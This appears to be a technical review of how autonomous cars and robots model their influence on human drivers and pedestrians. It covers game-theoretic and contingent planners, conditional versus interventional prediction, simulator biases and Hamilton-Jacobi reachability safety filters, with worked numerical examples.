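Sadigh's thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), sets out the method in full. Sadigh estimates the human's reward function from recordings of people in a driving simulator, using inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain the recorded driving. The basic method then uses that one function for every driver.

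A lot depends on getting this function right. At the human's best response, the slope of R_H with respect to u_H is zero. Differentiating that condition shows how far the response shifts when the robot's plan changes:

du_H*/du_R = −(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)⁻¹ · ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R

Consider an invented merge. A robot travelling at a steady 10 m/s moves into a lane 10 m ahead of a driver who is doing 15 m/s. Braking at s = 2 m/s² would keep a comfortable gap. The driver dislikes braking, and also dislikes braking less than s:

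R_H = −b² − w(s − b)²

Here b is the driver's braking and w is the weight the driver gives to safety. Setting the slope to zero gives b = s·w/(1 + w). If the robot's model has w = 3, it predicts braking at 1.5 m/s², which is enough for the driver to match the robot's speed with 1.7 m to spare. If the driver is looking at a phone and the true weight is 1/3, the braking is only 0.5 m/s², and the driver hits the robot after 2.3 s, even though the robot's optimisation is correct in both cases.

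Ten licensed drivers tried the method in a simple two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In the control runs, the car's reward covered only avoiding collisions and keeping up speed. In the other runs, Sadigh added a reward for a particular effect on the human, and the planner computed actions to produce that effect. The car merged in front of people to slow them down, blocked two lanes to move them into the third, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get them to cross first. People responded as intended, and all the effects were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

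This is good evidence that a car can influence drivers on purpose, at least in a simulator. It is weak evidence about safety, because the study measured whether people moved as planned, not how close the cars came to each other. The real drivers also did not match the model exactly. The 2018 journal version, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues), presents the method as a gain in efficiency. It describes the usual approach, which treats other cars as moving obstacles, as defensive but "physically safe". That description overstates the safety of fixed forecasts, given the drone collisions and the Zoox crash, but it fits the general pattern that ignoring a robot's influence on others mostly causes delays.

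### When the human is not a follower

The leader-follower model requires the human to know the robot's plan. Sadigh starts from a more modest idea, in which the human extrapolates from what the robot has done so far, and then sets that extrapolation equal to the robot's actual plan, on the grounds that the plan covers only a short time. For a car that has just begun to move, the two can be very different. The Lexus had been standing beside some sandbags while other cars drove past it. Extrapolating from that, the bus driver's best response was to keep going. A perfect follower can therefore still collide with the robot by responding to the wrong plan. (Google has not said that its car planned in this way, but the difficulty is the same for any planner that counts on a response.)

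The human may also understand the robot's plan and still not give way. Sadigh acknowledges that some drivers would not brake when a car merges in front of them. Others may try to lead, by committing first and leaving the robot to respond. Sadigh also concedes that the thesis's model of the human "would certainly not work well in adversarial scenarios", but a driver doesn't have to be hostile to go first. Anyone who has noticed that robot cars usually stop has a reason to do it. If the robot is also planning as the leader, both will go and they may collide.

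The thesis therefore goes on to let the robot test what kind of driver it is dealing with. The robot keeps a belief over a few possible reward functions, such as those of an attentive and a distracted driver, and earns an extra reward for reducing its uncertainty:

λ × (entropy of the belief before − entropy of the belief after)

Entropy measures how spread out the belief is, and λ sets how much the robot will give up to learn more. This reward leads the car to nudge towards the next lane, brake lightly in front of someone or inch into an intersection, because attentive and distracted drivers react differently. Eight people took part in a second simulator study, sometimes paying attention and sometimes playing a game on a phone. Across all conditions, the car gave "attentive" an average probability of 0.66 when the driver was attentive and 0.34 when the driver was distracted. Its estimates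 were better when it probed than when it only watched.

Those averages still leave about a third of the probability on the wrong type of driver, and probing is itself risky. Sadigh reports that the car sometimes got dangerously close to the human's vehicle and even collided with it, and attributes this to a reward function that did not balance safety against progress well enough. A robot that probes needs to be able to respond safely when the other driver does not give way.

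### Three planners at an intersection

Rhinehart and colleagues built their driving experiment around this problem. They compared their overconfident and underconfident planners with a third that makes *contingent* plans, which specify in advance what its own car will do for each way the other car might behave.

Let S(r, h) be the score when the robot follows path r and the human follows path h. It is high when the robot ends near its goal and the two paths look like plausible driving. Simplified a little, the planners solve these problems:

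| Planner | What it chooses | What it maximises |
|---|---|---|
| Underconfident | one path r | average of S(r, h), with h from a forecast that ignores r |
| Overconfident | both paths, r and h | S(r, h) |
| Contingent | a policy π, which sets the robot's next move according to what the human has done so far | average of S, with h responding to the robot's moves |

Suppose a robot is turning left across the path of an oncoming car, whose driver yields 60% of the time once the robot has entered the intersection.

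| Plan | Other car yields | Other car does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait outside until it has passed | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Enter, then turn regardless | 10 | −100 | −34 |
| Enter, then wait regardless | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Enter, then turn only if it yields | 10 | 3 | 7.2 |

The overconfident planner aims for the outcome worth 10 and turns regardless of what the other driver does. The underconfident planner can choose only among the fixed paths in the top three rows, so it waits outside. Knowing that it can influence the other driver would not help it much, because waiting outside is the best of those three paths even with the correct 60%. The robot scores higher if it can decide after seeing what the other driver does. Rhinehart and colleagues derive this in general from the fact that making the best choice in each case gives an average score at least as high as any single choice made in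 advance. Once the robot has entered, the best single choice is worth 3, while choosing after the other driver has acted is worth 7.2.

The contingent planner also needs to model its influence on other drivers. Suppose a robot plans to turn if the other driver yields, but doesn't model that entering the intersection makes yielding more likely. It then has no reason to enter, so it waits outside, where the other driver has no reason to yield.

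The contingent plan is also much less sensitive to a bad forecast. In the example, turning regardless beats waiting outside only if the other driver yields at least 95% of the time, while the contingent plan does so if the chance is above one in seven. Estimating this chance at 60% when it is really 20% would therefore do little harm to a robot that checks before it turns.

### What the experiment found

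Rhinehart and colleagues tested the planners in the driving simulator CARLA on three manoeuvres: a left turn across an oncoming car, overtaking a car that might speed up to prevent it, and a right turn from a stop sign into an occupied lane. In each, the robot had to begin the manoeuvre before the other car decided whether to make room. Each planner had 30 runs per manoeuvre, ten at each of three locations not used in training. The table shows in how many runs the robot reached its goal, then in how many it did so as quickly as an expert would and without a near-collision.

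| Planner | Left turn | Overtaking | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 30 / 9 | 29 / 12 | 23 / 9 |
| Underconfident | 30 / 0 | 30 / 0 | 30 / 0 |
| Contingent | 29 / 28 | 27 / 27 | 27 / 27 |

The second number in each pair is easy to misread because slow runs and dangerous runs count equally as failures. The underconfident planner scores the lowest of the three because it was slow. The overconfident planner scores higher, but it reached the goal in all 30 left turns, so the 21 that did not count as fast and safe were presumably near-collisions with cars that did not yield. Anyone who cares more about crashes than about delay would rank the overconfident planner below the underconfident one.

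The contingent planner did nearly as well as the expert in all three tasks, but it failed to reach its goal in 7 of 90 runs, while the underconfident planner always reached its goal. The result is early, and the conditions favoured the method. The only other car followed a script, and the robot's model was trained on recordings from the same kind of script. Those recordings therefore contained roughly the right mixture of yielding and not yielding, which recordings of ordinary traffic might not.

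### Edge forward, watch, then go or wait

A robot following a contingent plan for a left turn edges into the intersection, far enough to show the oncoming driver that it means to turn but not so far that it blocks the driver's lane. It then watches whether the car slows. If the car slows, the robot completes the turn; otherwise, it stays where it is until the car has passed.

Mustafa, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2024), in *RACP*, write a plan of this kind as a shared opening followed by branches. The robot minimises

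J_shared(from now until t_b) + Σ p(λ) · J(from t_b onwards, λ), summed over the partner's possible intentions λ,

where J is a cost and p(λ) is the probability of each intention. The opening has to be safe whatever the partner intends, while each branch has to be safe for only one intention. At the branching time t_b, the robot picks a branch, and the plan takes for granted that the robot will know the partner's intention by then. If t_b is too early, the robot may take the wrong branch and collide. If it is very late, the robot spends most of its time on the cautious shared part and gains little from having branches.

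Physics also limits t_b, because the robot must decide while it can still stop short of the partner's path. Suppose that path begins 4 m ahead of the robot, and the robot needs 0.5 s to react and can brake at 7 m/s². The partner is 40 m from the crossing point and travelling at 10 m/s. A partner who yields takes 1 s to respond and then brakes at 2 m/s².

| Speed at which the robot edges forward | Last moment at which it can decide to stop | How much a yielding partner has slowed by then |
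|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 3.4 s | 4.9 m/s |
| 2 m/s | 1.4 s | 0.7 m/s |
| 3 m/s | 0.6 s | not at all |

At 1 m/s, the robot can easily tell whether its partner is yielding. At 2 m/s, it has to decide from a change in speed that its sensors might barely detect. At 3 m/s, it must commit before the partner has begun to react. Its plan may include a branch for a partner who does not yield, but the robot can never use that branch, so in practice it acts like an overconfident planner that assumes the partner will yield.

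The Lexus was moving at just under 2 mph, so with the same reaction time and brakes, it could have stopped in about half a metre. Urmson mentioned that "there was some momentum involved", but at that speed there cannot have been much. For nearly three seconds, the bus was visibly not slowing, or not slowing enough, and the Lexus kept moving into its path.

The latest safe branching time can be calculated in advance, but Mustafa and colleagues point out that the calculation must allow for the partner's worst behaviour and is hard to extend to several vehicles. Their planner updates the probabilities p(λ) as it observes the other car and adds a measure of risk to the cost function. The part of the plan shared by all branches, before they split, therefore depends on how likely each intention currently looks. Even so, once the robot has passed the last point where it could stop, it relies on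 a partner who has started braking to keep braking.

### A game-based planner from 2025

Distelzweig and colleagues let the influence run in both directions. Their planner, BIBeR, which they published in December 2025, starts with 128 candidate paths for the robot and five forecast paths for each surrounding car, all covering the next four seconds. It then goes through the vehicles one at a time, beginning with the robot, and shifts weight towards the paths that work best given what the others will probably do. After ten rounds, the weights are close to an equilibrium. In each round,

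new weight = old weight × e^(cR),

where R is the path's reward and c is the planner's confidence, between 0 and 1, that its revised forecast describes that driver. The confidence comes from comparing the driver's recent movement with both the revised forecast and the original one, which ignored interaction. At c = 1, a path with a reward 2 points higher than another gains on it by a factor of 7.4 per round. At c = 0.1 the factor is 1.2, so the path needs all ten rounds to gain as much as it would in one round at c = 1. When a driver stops behaving as the game predicts, the forecast therefore stays closer to the original, and the robot counts less on a response.

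Game-based planners like this one still face the problem of multiple equilibria that Dragan described. When there are two, as in the bus crash, the one the planner finds can depend on the starting forecast and the order of the updates, and the human driver may be acting on the other.

Distelzweig and colleagues tested BIBeR in nuPlan, a simulator that draws its traffic scenes from recorded driving. A learned model controlled the surrounding cars, which reacted to the robot. The scores run from 0 to 100 and combine collisions, progress, comfort and rule-following.

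| Planner | How it treats other cars | 30 lane changes in traffic | 1,118 mostly routine scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid | fixed forecast | 54.3 | 89.4 |
| SPDM | fixed forecast | 63.4 | 88.5 |
| GameFormer | joint planning | 38.0 | 78.1 |
| Diffusion Planner | joint planning | 29.8 | 77.8 |
| DTPP | influence in both directions | 45.9 | 62.4 |
| BIBeR | influence in both directions | 70.0 | 87.4 |

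BIBeR and SPDM make the most informative comparison because both choose from the same set of candidate paths. BIBeR, which models influence, scored 6.6 points higher than SPDM in the lane changes and about one point lower in routine driving, where there is less to negotiate. With 30 scenes, a few lucky ones could account for much of the lane-change gain. The gain also depended on the simulated drivers, since a variant of BIBeR led SPDM by only 84.5 to 84.1 in the lane changes when simpler, rule-based cars surrounded the robot. Modelling influence does not guarantee a better planner. DTPP also models influence in both directions, and it scored below both planners with fixed forecasts.

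The joint planners did worst in the lane changes, as expected if they were counting on other cars to comply, but they differ from the other planners in too many ways for the table to prove that this was the cause. A more controlled test also suggests this explanation. Distelzweig and colleagues replaced BIBeR's starting forecasts, which treat each car separately, with ones from a model that predicts all the cars together. BIBeR's score on a wider set of 80 difficult scenes fell from 55.6 to 49.4. They think this happened because the joint forecasts had already fixed one outcome for the interaction, so the planner could not choose another.

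A combined score can hide a loss of safety, as the fast-and-safe count did in CARLA. On a set of ordinary scenes, BIBeR's overall score rose from 61.9 before the first round of updates to 90.9 after the tenth. Nearly all of the gain came from getting further along the road, which raised the progress score from 47.0 to 87.1. The no-collision score fell from 99.3 to 98.9, and the score for keeping a safe time to collision fell from 97.5 to 95.0. Some loss was to be expected because the starting plan was extremely cautious. Turning on the confidence estimate improved the time-to-collision score, especially in the lane changes, but had no consistent effect on the other scores.

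## Why do models learned from data overstate a robot's influence?

A robot that plans around people's reactions needs to know how likely each reaction is. Engineers usually estimate this from recordings of ordinary traffic, in which human drivers merge, cross and turn in front of each other. But human drivers tend to go when they can tell that the other driver will let them in. The recordings therefore contain many successful merges, and a robot that merges without the same information will succeed less often than those drivers did.

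### Learning from what drivers did

In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to predict what another agent will do if the robot takes a given action. They trained it on 19 million recorded scenes, equivalent to 18 years of continuous driving. In each scene, they picked one vehicle at random to stand in for the robot. The network received that vehicle's actual future path as an extra input, along with the lanes, the traffic lights and the recent movements of everyone nearby. It then predicted where up to 20 other vehicles would go over the next 15 seconds.

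For each vehicle, the network predicts a set of possible paths, a probability for each path and a margin of uncertainty around each point on it. Training adjusts the network so that it gives a high probability to the paths the vehicles took. In 5% of the examples, the network received no future path, so it also learned to make marginal predictions. After training, a planner can replace the recorded path with any plan the robot is considering.

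Tolstaya and colleagues measure influence by how far a plan moves the forecast. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the conditional and marginal predictions:

D = Σ P(u_H | x, u_R) · log [ P(u_H | x, u_R) / P(u_H | x) ], summed over the partner's possible actions u_H.

D is zero if the plan leaves the forecast unchanged, and it grows as the two forecasts diverge. Averaging D over all the plans the first vehicle might follow gives a single score for how much the two vehicles interact.

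Tolstaya and colleagues found that knowing one vehicle's future path reduced their network's error in predicting the others by about 10%, but only part of that gain came from learning how drivers influence each other. In one scene that their score picked out, two cars slowed down side by side because a traffic light had changed, and neither was reacting to the other. The researchers acknowledge that their model can't distinguish correlation from causation. They suggest first checking whether a human driver would be likely to follow a plan, because the model has little basis for predicting how others would respond to an unlikely one.

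### Seeing a merge and making one

*Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) argues that planners use the wrong kind of prediction from these models. A conditional prediction, P(u_H | x, u_R), describes what partners did in the recorded cases where someone drove the way the robot plans to. The planner needs an *interventional prediction*, P(u_H | x, do(u_R)), which describes what the partner would do if the robot followed that plan, regardless of why a human might have chosen it. The "do" notation comes from Judea Pearl's theory of causation.

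An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Half of drivers are courteous and always yield, leaving a gap for anyone waiting to merge, whether or not that person takes it. The other half never yield. Merging drivers are good at telling the two apart, so they go 90% of the time in front of a courteous driver and 10% of the time otherwise. In 100 recorded encounters and 100 robot merges, the numbers are:

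| | Courteous drivers | Other drivers | Share who yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded driver goes | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| Recorded driver waits | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| Robot always goes | 50 | 50 | 50% |

A conditional model trained on these recordings correctly estimates that 90% of drivers yielded when someone merged. A robot that merges whenever the model predicts at least an 80% chance of yielding would therefore always merge, and half the drivers it met would not make room.

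Merging has no influence in this example, because each driver's behaviour depends only on whether he or she is courteous. But the forecast moves from 50% to 90% when the plan is to go and to 10% when the plan is to wait. The KL divergence is therefore 0.53 bits in both cases, out of a possible 1 bit. The score measures how much one driver's action reveals about the other driver, which can differ from how much it affects the other driver.

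The gap disappears if the robot observes the same cues as the recorded drivers. Suppose those drivers merged only when they saw the other driver wave, and they saw a wave from 90% of courteous drivers and 10% of the others. Of the drivers who seem to wave, 90% yield, no matter who is merging or why. If the model's input includes the wave, its 90% forecast is right for the robot too. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) states that, in general, the two predictions match only when the recorded action carries no information about the world beyond the history the model already has.

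With c standing for the cue, the correct forecast for a robot that can't see it is

P(u_H | x, do(u_R)) = Σ P(u_H | x, c, u_R) · P(c | x), summed over the possible cues c.

In the example, half of all drivers wave, which gives ½ × 90% + ½ × 10% = 50%. But an engineer can use this formula only if the recordings include the cue, and many don't. Tolstaya and colleagues list vehicle features including position, speed, acceleration and turn signals, but not waves or eye contact. The formula also needs data on drivers who went even though they saw no wave, and the example has none. The model's forecast for going without a wave would therefore be guesswork even if the robot could see waves perfectly.

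A model can also understate the robot's influence when the recordings contain too little variety. If drivers in a given situation nearly always do the same thing, the model can predict what happens next without using the action it was given. *AnyGoal* (2026) describes how such a model can ignore the action altogether and give the same forecast for every plan. Missing cues therefore don't always lead a model to overstate influence. They do in merging because people choose to merge when they expect the other driver to cooperate.

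### Forecasts that use the future

The example that Tang and colleagues simulated themselves involves a different mistake. A human-driven car and a robot car are each 15 m from the point where their paths cross. The human is driving at 8 m/s and the robot at 5 m/s. At every moment, whichever car would arrive first at its current speed has priority. The human therefore starts with priority, but the robot accelerates at 5 m/s² until it reaches 10 m/s.

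If the human holds 8 m/s, the robot gains priority only after about 0.8 s. By then the human is 8.6 m from the crossing point and would have to brake at 3.7 m/s² to stop before it. If the human doesn't brake, the two cars arrive about an eighth of a second apart.

Tang and colleagues estimated the conditional prediction from simulations in which simulated human drivers control both cars. According to that prediction, the human always yields and the cars never collide. But when the robot carried out the plan in 10,000 simulated trials, the human sometimes did not yield, and the cars sometimes collided. Even when the human did yield, the braking began much later than predicted.

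A human in the robot's position would rarely keep accelerating unless the other car had already slowed. A model given the robot's full accelerating path can therefore infer that the other car must have slowed. In effect, it predicts how the other driver would behave if they knew the robot's plan in advance.

Tang and colleagues tested whether real prediction models do this by examining Trajectron++, a widely used model that can take the robot's future path as an input. They divided the robot's path over the next six seconds into three equal parts and measured how much each part improved the forecast of other vehicles during the first two seconds. Their measure, the Shapley value, is the average gain in accuracy from adding one part to every possible combination of the others. The second and third parts should contribute nothing, since nobody can react to movements the robot hasn't made yet.

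On nuScenes, a public driving dataset, those two parts accounted for 37% to 41% of the gain, depending on the measure of accuracy. When the researchers blocked the connection that let the network use the whole path at once, the later parts' contribution fell to practically zero.

The average effect was small in absolute terms, with a total gain in position accuracy of about 2 cm over those two seconds. But most traffic scenes contain little interaction, so an average is weak evidence about the merges and crossings where a robot would rely on the forecast. Tang and colleagues did not test whether the error causes collisions on the road, which they considered expensive and dangerous to measure.

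*MotionLM* (Seff, Cera et al., 2023) reports a similar effect in a Waymo model that builds its forecasts half a second at a time. Each vehicle's next move depends only on moves already made. To predict responses to a plan, the researchers fixed the robot's moves and let the model generate everyone else's. This raised the model's main accuracy score by 3.7% over a marginal prediction. When they let the model see the robot's entire future path, the gain rose to 8.2%, but they attribute the better score largely to predictions that make no sense as reactions.

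The paper illustrates this with a robot car stopped behind another car. In recordings, when the rear car moves forward, the front car has nearly always moved first. A model given the robot's whole planned path can therefore predict from the robot's plan to move forward that the front car will move. It can then rate driving straight at a stationary car as safe.

A step-by-step model avoids this mistake without special training. *INTERACT*, for instance, turns an existing model of this type into a conditional one without retraining it. But the courteous-driver problem remains: once the fixed plan has the robot pulling out, the model can treat that move as a sign that the other driver is courteous, because it was one in the recordings. Seff and colleagues don't claim to have solved this, and note that recordings alone can't in general reveal the effects of interventions when something relevant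 is hidden.

### Why the better score can be misleading

Researchers usually compare prediction models by how well they match recorded traffic. This favours a conditional model over an interventional one, because the recorded drivers chose their actions in response to the people around them. In the Trajectron++ experiment, the original conditional model improved a likelihood score by 13.4% over the marginal model, and the corrected version by only 4.8%. Someone choosing by that score would pick the model with the fault. (The correction probably removed some legitimate information too, because the first two seconds of the robot's path also became less useful.)

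The same problem affects some of the best evidence for conditional models. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022) found in *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* that conditioning reduced prediction error by about 10% on 28,396 urban scenes. It also helped their planner choose paths closer to those of human drivers on a separate set of 2,246 scenes. But they scored the planner against what a human had done in each recording, so no other road user ever responded to the planner's choices.

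Their result supports using a conditional model when the robot picks the plan that a human with the same information would have picked. But a planner often compares many plans and chooses the one with the best forecast, and that plan may look best only because the model is too optimistic about it. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) warns that planners using conditional predictions may become too aggressive because they implicitly expect others to yield or adapt.

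Huang and colleagues also found errors that made the planner more cautious. For some unusual plans, their model predicted that other cars would not react and would collide with the robot, so the planner rejected those plans. The robot loses some options this way, but the error is much less dangerous than predicting that everyone will get out of the way.

### Pedestrians who always make room

A simulator avoids the problem of hidden cues, because the robot can try any action and observe the result. But the simulated people respond however the designer programmed them to, and a robot trained among them learns to expect the same from real people.

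Researchers who train robots to cross crowds have known about this problem for years. *Crowd-Robot Interaction* (2018) uses a "visible" setting, where simulated pedestrians avoid the robot as well as each other, and an "invisible" setting, where they avoid only each other. The pedestrians follow ORCA, a successor to the reciprocal velocity obstacle in which each agent does half of the avoiding.

Both settings train the robot by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for reaching its goal and penalises collisions. In the visible setting, a robot can earn that reward by heading straight at people. Each pedestrian keeps recalculating its half of the correction, so it will get out of the way of a robot that does nothing to avoid a collision, as long as the pedestrian starts early enough. *Decentralized Structural-RNN for Robot Crowd Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) chose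 the invisible setting to prevent the robot from learning an extremely aggressive strategy that forces everyone to yield.

In the invisible setting, the robot has to do all the avoiding itself. It is effectively trained among stubborn partners who walk towards their own goals but never try to hit it.

*Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) compares robots trained in the invisible setting, where pedestrians ignore the robot, with robots trained in the visible setting, where pedestrians react to it. Among pedestrians who ignored the robot, the success rate was 96.9% for robots trained in the invisible setting and 50.5% for those trained in the visible setting. Robots trained in the visible setting had few collisions when pedestrians cooperated, but robots trained in the invisible setting had even fewer. *SoNIC* (2024) also reports that robots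 trained in the invisible setting adapt to pedestrians who react, while robots trained in the visible setting do not adapt to pedestrians who ignore them.

The same robots, with the same sensors, failed half the time when people did not cooperate. This is strong evidence that a robot can learn to rely too heavily on people's cooperation. Real crowds fall somewhere between the two settings, since most people avoid a robot they see but some are looking at their phones.

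A robot trained in the invisible setting never sees anyone make room for it, so it can't learn when to expect that. In a crowd with no gaps, it may wait or take a long detour where a person would edge forward. The setting is still common. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) tests robots among 20 pedestrians who don't react to them, partly so that the robots can't exploit human cooperation by moving aggressively.

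### Charging the robot for the influence it expects

One remedy is to start from a marginal prediction and penalize the planner for every departure from it. *Interactive Joint Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chen, Veer and colleagues, 2023) describes a joint planner, which plans paths for the robot and nearby cars together. It penalizes plans in which another car leaves its forecast path, and plans in which that car accelerates or brakes sharply.

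In a simplified version, suppose two cars need 6 m more space between them. The robot can provide r metres and the partner p metres, and the planner minimises

η_e r² + η_o p², where r + p = 6.

The solution is p = 6η_e / (η_e + η_o). If the two weights are equal, the plan relies on the partner to provide 3 m. If η_o is nine times as large as η_e, the plan relies on only 0.6 m, and as η_o grows further, it approaches the fixed-partner assumption. The penalty limits how much influence the plan can rely on but doesn't measure how much the robot actually has. Chen and colleagues set the weights by hand and say the main thing missing is data on how traffic would have responded to actions nobody took.

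The study compared three planners in 50 simulated scenes based on recorded driving in Boston. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Planner | Avoiding at-fault collisions | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint planning with the penalty | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Same planner, but other cars keep to their forecast | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Chooses among sampled paths using conditional predictions | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

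The planner with the fixed forecast made the most progress but did worst on collisions. This is an exception to the pattern in which ignoring influence mainly slows the robot down. Chen and colleagues suspect that when several cars were close by, no path fit all their forecasts, and the planner overreacted to the poor ones. Removing conditional predictions from the third planner led to more safety violations, which lowered its overall score to 0.64. So a model that may overstate influence can still be safer than a bad forecast that ignores it.

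The penalty did not remove the risk of relying on others. Chen and colleagues blame the few remaining collisions on other cars that failed to yield while turning right or changing lanes, and they found no clear mistake by their planner. They may be right about who was at fault, but a robot that expects too much cooperation would collide in the same way.

### Joint forecasts inside a planner

Another approach, used by the game-based planner BIBeR, is to learn only marginal predictions from recordings and calculate the reactions separately. When Distelzweig and colleagues replaced BIBeR's marginal predictions with joint ones, it did worse on the 80 difficult scenes mentioned earlier and on three other sets of scenes. Its score fell from 89.8 to 81.9 on 1,118 mostly routine scenes and by almost 9 points on the other two sets.

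If the researchers are right that joint forecasts fix the outcome of an interaction before the planner can influence it, a forecast with more information about interactions can be less useful for planning.

The experiment compared only one model of each type, and the two networks differ in other ways, so the joint forecasts may not be the only cause. The simulated cars also followed a simple rule for keeping their distance. A planner that calculates other drivers' reactions itself relies on assumptions about what those drivers want, which can also be wrong.

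### Simulated futures that leave out the crash

Some newer systems use a *world model*, a network that generates a video of what the robot's camera would see if the robot followed a given plan. The planner can compare the videos for several plans. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that giving such a model an action as input doesn't mean it has learned the action's effects. Recordings contain outcomes only for the actions people took, not for the ones they rejected.

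Recordings also leave out most bad outcomes. Crashes are rare, and the drivers who collect the data usually resolve a conflict before it leads to a crash. In *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested how this affects two existing models, Vista and GEM. They gave each model one frame from each of 100 dashcam videos, taken about half a second before a real collision, along with the path the car then followed. Vista generated a collision in 9 of the 100 cases and GEM in 12.

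The models most often avoided the crash by making the robot's car leave the path it was supposed to follow, for instance by stopping. This is closer to ignoring the robot's action than to overstating its influence. In other videos, the vehicle ahead kept pace with the robot so that the gap never closed, much like the stationary car that was expected to move because the robot did. Sometimes the other vehicle changed course or vanished.

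The researchers trained a new model on a roughly equal mix of routine driving and accident videos, giving extra weight to the parts of the image that contain other road users. It generated a collision in 86 of the 100 cases. It also generated collisions in 8% of 50 uneventful clips from the accident dataset, compared with 2% for the older models. On clips from ordinary driving data, its rate was no more than 1%.

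They then drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart and had the models choose between braking and continuing. Once the dummy started to cross, the new model chose to brake at all 30 decision points and Vista at 30% of them. In one example, Vista's video kept the dummy at a constant distance although the van was supposed to be approaching it. Before the dummy moved, the new model braked unnecessarily at 3 of 30 points, and Vista at none.

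Adding crashes to the data corrects the bias towards safe outcomes, but the model's predictions are still conditional rather than interventional. A video of a crash doesn't show what the other driver would have done if the first had waited. Ma and colleagues recommend methods for supporting claims about untried actions, including controlled experiments where possible. The van test was a controlled experiment, but a dummy on a cart can't respond to a van, so the test couldn't measure how much a real pedestrian would respond.

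## What does treating the partner as an adversary prevent, and what does it cost?

The usual way to apply the worst-case assumption is *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, which finds the states from which a hostile partner could force a collision. In *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021) describe it as a predominant approach to building safety filters, but one that makes them intervene too often.

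### Working backwards from a collision

The calculation starts from the *failure set*, the joint states that count as a collision. It then adds the states from which the partner can force a collision in one step, whatever the robot does. Next it adds the states from which the partner can force the robot into one of those states, and so on. Together these states form the *backward reachable tube*, which is the unsafe set under the worst-case assumption.

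In an invented example, a delivery robot is in a straight corridor with a doorway behind it. It can drive at 1 m/s in either direction, and nobody can follow it through the doorway. A person farther along the corridor can approach at up to w m/s. Coming within 0.5 m of each other counts as a collision.

When the robot is 1 m from the doorway, it needs 1 s to get back. In that second the person covers up to w metres and the robot moves 1 m away, so the gap shrinks by up to w − 1 metres. Every further metre from the doorway adds the same amount, so the unsafe set contains all states with

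gap < 0.5 + (w − 1) × (distance to the doorway).

| Robot's distance from the doorway | Unsafe gap if the person may run (w = 3) | Unsafe gap if the person may only walk briskly (w = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | under 0.5 m | under 0.5 m |
| 1 m | under 2.5 m | under 1.0 m |
| 2 m | under 4.5 m | under 1.5 m |
| 3 m | under 6.5 m | under 2.0 m |

The narrow bound lets the robot work 3 m from the doorway with someone 4 m away. If that person starts running toward the robot, they come within 0.5 m of it after 1.75 s. Even if the robot turns back at once, it is still 1.25 m from the doorway at that point. Under the wide bound, the robot would have turned back earlier. But the wide bound also keeps the robot from going 3 m out while anyone is within 6.5 m, even someone standing still and reading a noticeboard.

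A faster robot would help as much as a narrower bound. If the robot could retreat as fast as people can run, the unsafe gap would be 0.5 m everywhere.

The safety filter takes over only at the boundary of the unsafe set, where it applies the robot's best action against the partner's worst action. In the corridor, that action is to drive back to the doorway.

Tian and colleagues contrast backward reachability with forward reachability, which computes everywhere the person could be and plans a path that avoids all of it. Suppose the robot is at the doorway and wants to drive 3 m out, and a person is standing 10 m away. Together they could close 12 m in 3 s, so the forward method rejects the plan. The backward method takes into account that the robot can turn round later, so it lets the robot set off. If the person stays put, the robot drives the full 3 m and stops 7 m away from them.

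### The reach-avoid equation

The same calculation can include a goal. Pandya and colleagues write it as

V(x) = max{ g(x), min{ l(x), min over u_R of max over u_H of V(x⁺) } }.

- g(x) is positive in a collision and otherwise zero or negative. In the corridor, g is 0.5 minus the gap.
- l(x) is zero or negative once the robot has reached its goal. In the corridor, l is the distance to the doorway.
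- x⁺ is the next state. The robot picks the action u_R that makes V(x⁺) as low as possible, given that the partner will answer with the u_H that makes it as high as possible. This makes the game *zero-sum*, because whatever one player gains, the other loses.
- The inner "min" gives the robot credit for reaching the goal now or later.
- The outer "max" means that reaching the goal later can't cancel out a collision now.

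If V(x) ≤ 0, the robot can reach its goal without a collision whatever the partner does. Suppose the robot is 1 m from the doorway, the person may run at 3 m/s, and each step lasts 1 s. If the gap between them is 2 m, the robot's best move is to retreat, but the person can still close the gap to zero. At zero gap, g is 0.5, so V(x) = max{−1.5, min{1, 0.5}} = 0.5 and the person can force a collision. If the gap is 3 m, the robot reaches the doorway with 1 m to spare, so V(x) ≤ 0.

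A positive V can also mean that the robot could stay safe but might never reach its goal. A filter that only has to prevent collisions therefore leaves out l(x). Tian and colleagues, like many others, also reverse the signs, so that V ≤ 0 marks the unsafe set. As the time steps shrink to zero, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation that software solves on a grid of states.

### What is guaranteed

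If the robot starts outside the unsafe set, then by the equation it has at least one action that keeps it outside, whatever the partner does next. The same holds at each later step, so the robot never collides. This guarantee holds only if the robot knows the current state, the model of how both agents move is right, the value function V is exact, and the partner's actions stay inside the control bound.

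The argument doesn't need a model of influence. Let the partner respond to the robot in any way at all, u_H = ρ(x, u_R). As long as the response is in the control bound U_H,

V(x⁺ under that response) ≤ max over u_H of V(x⁺).

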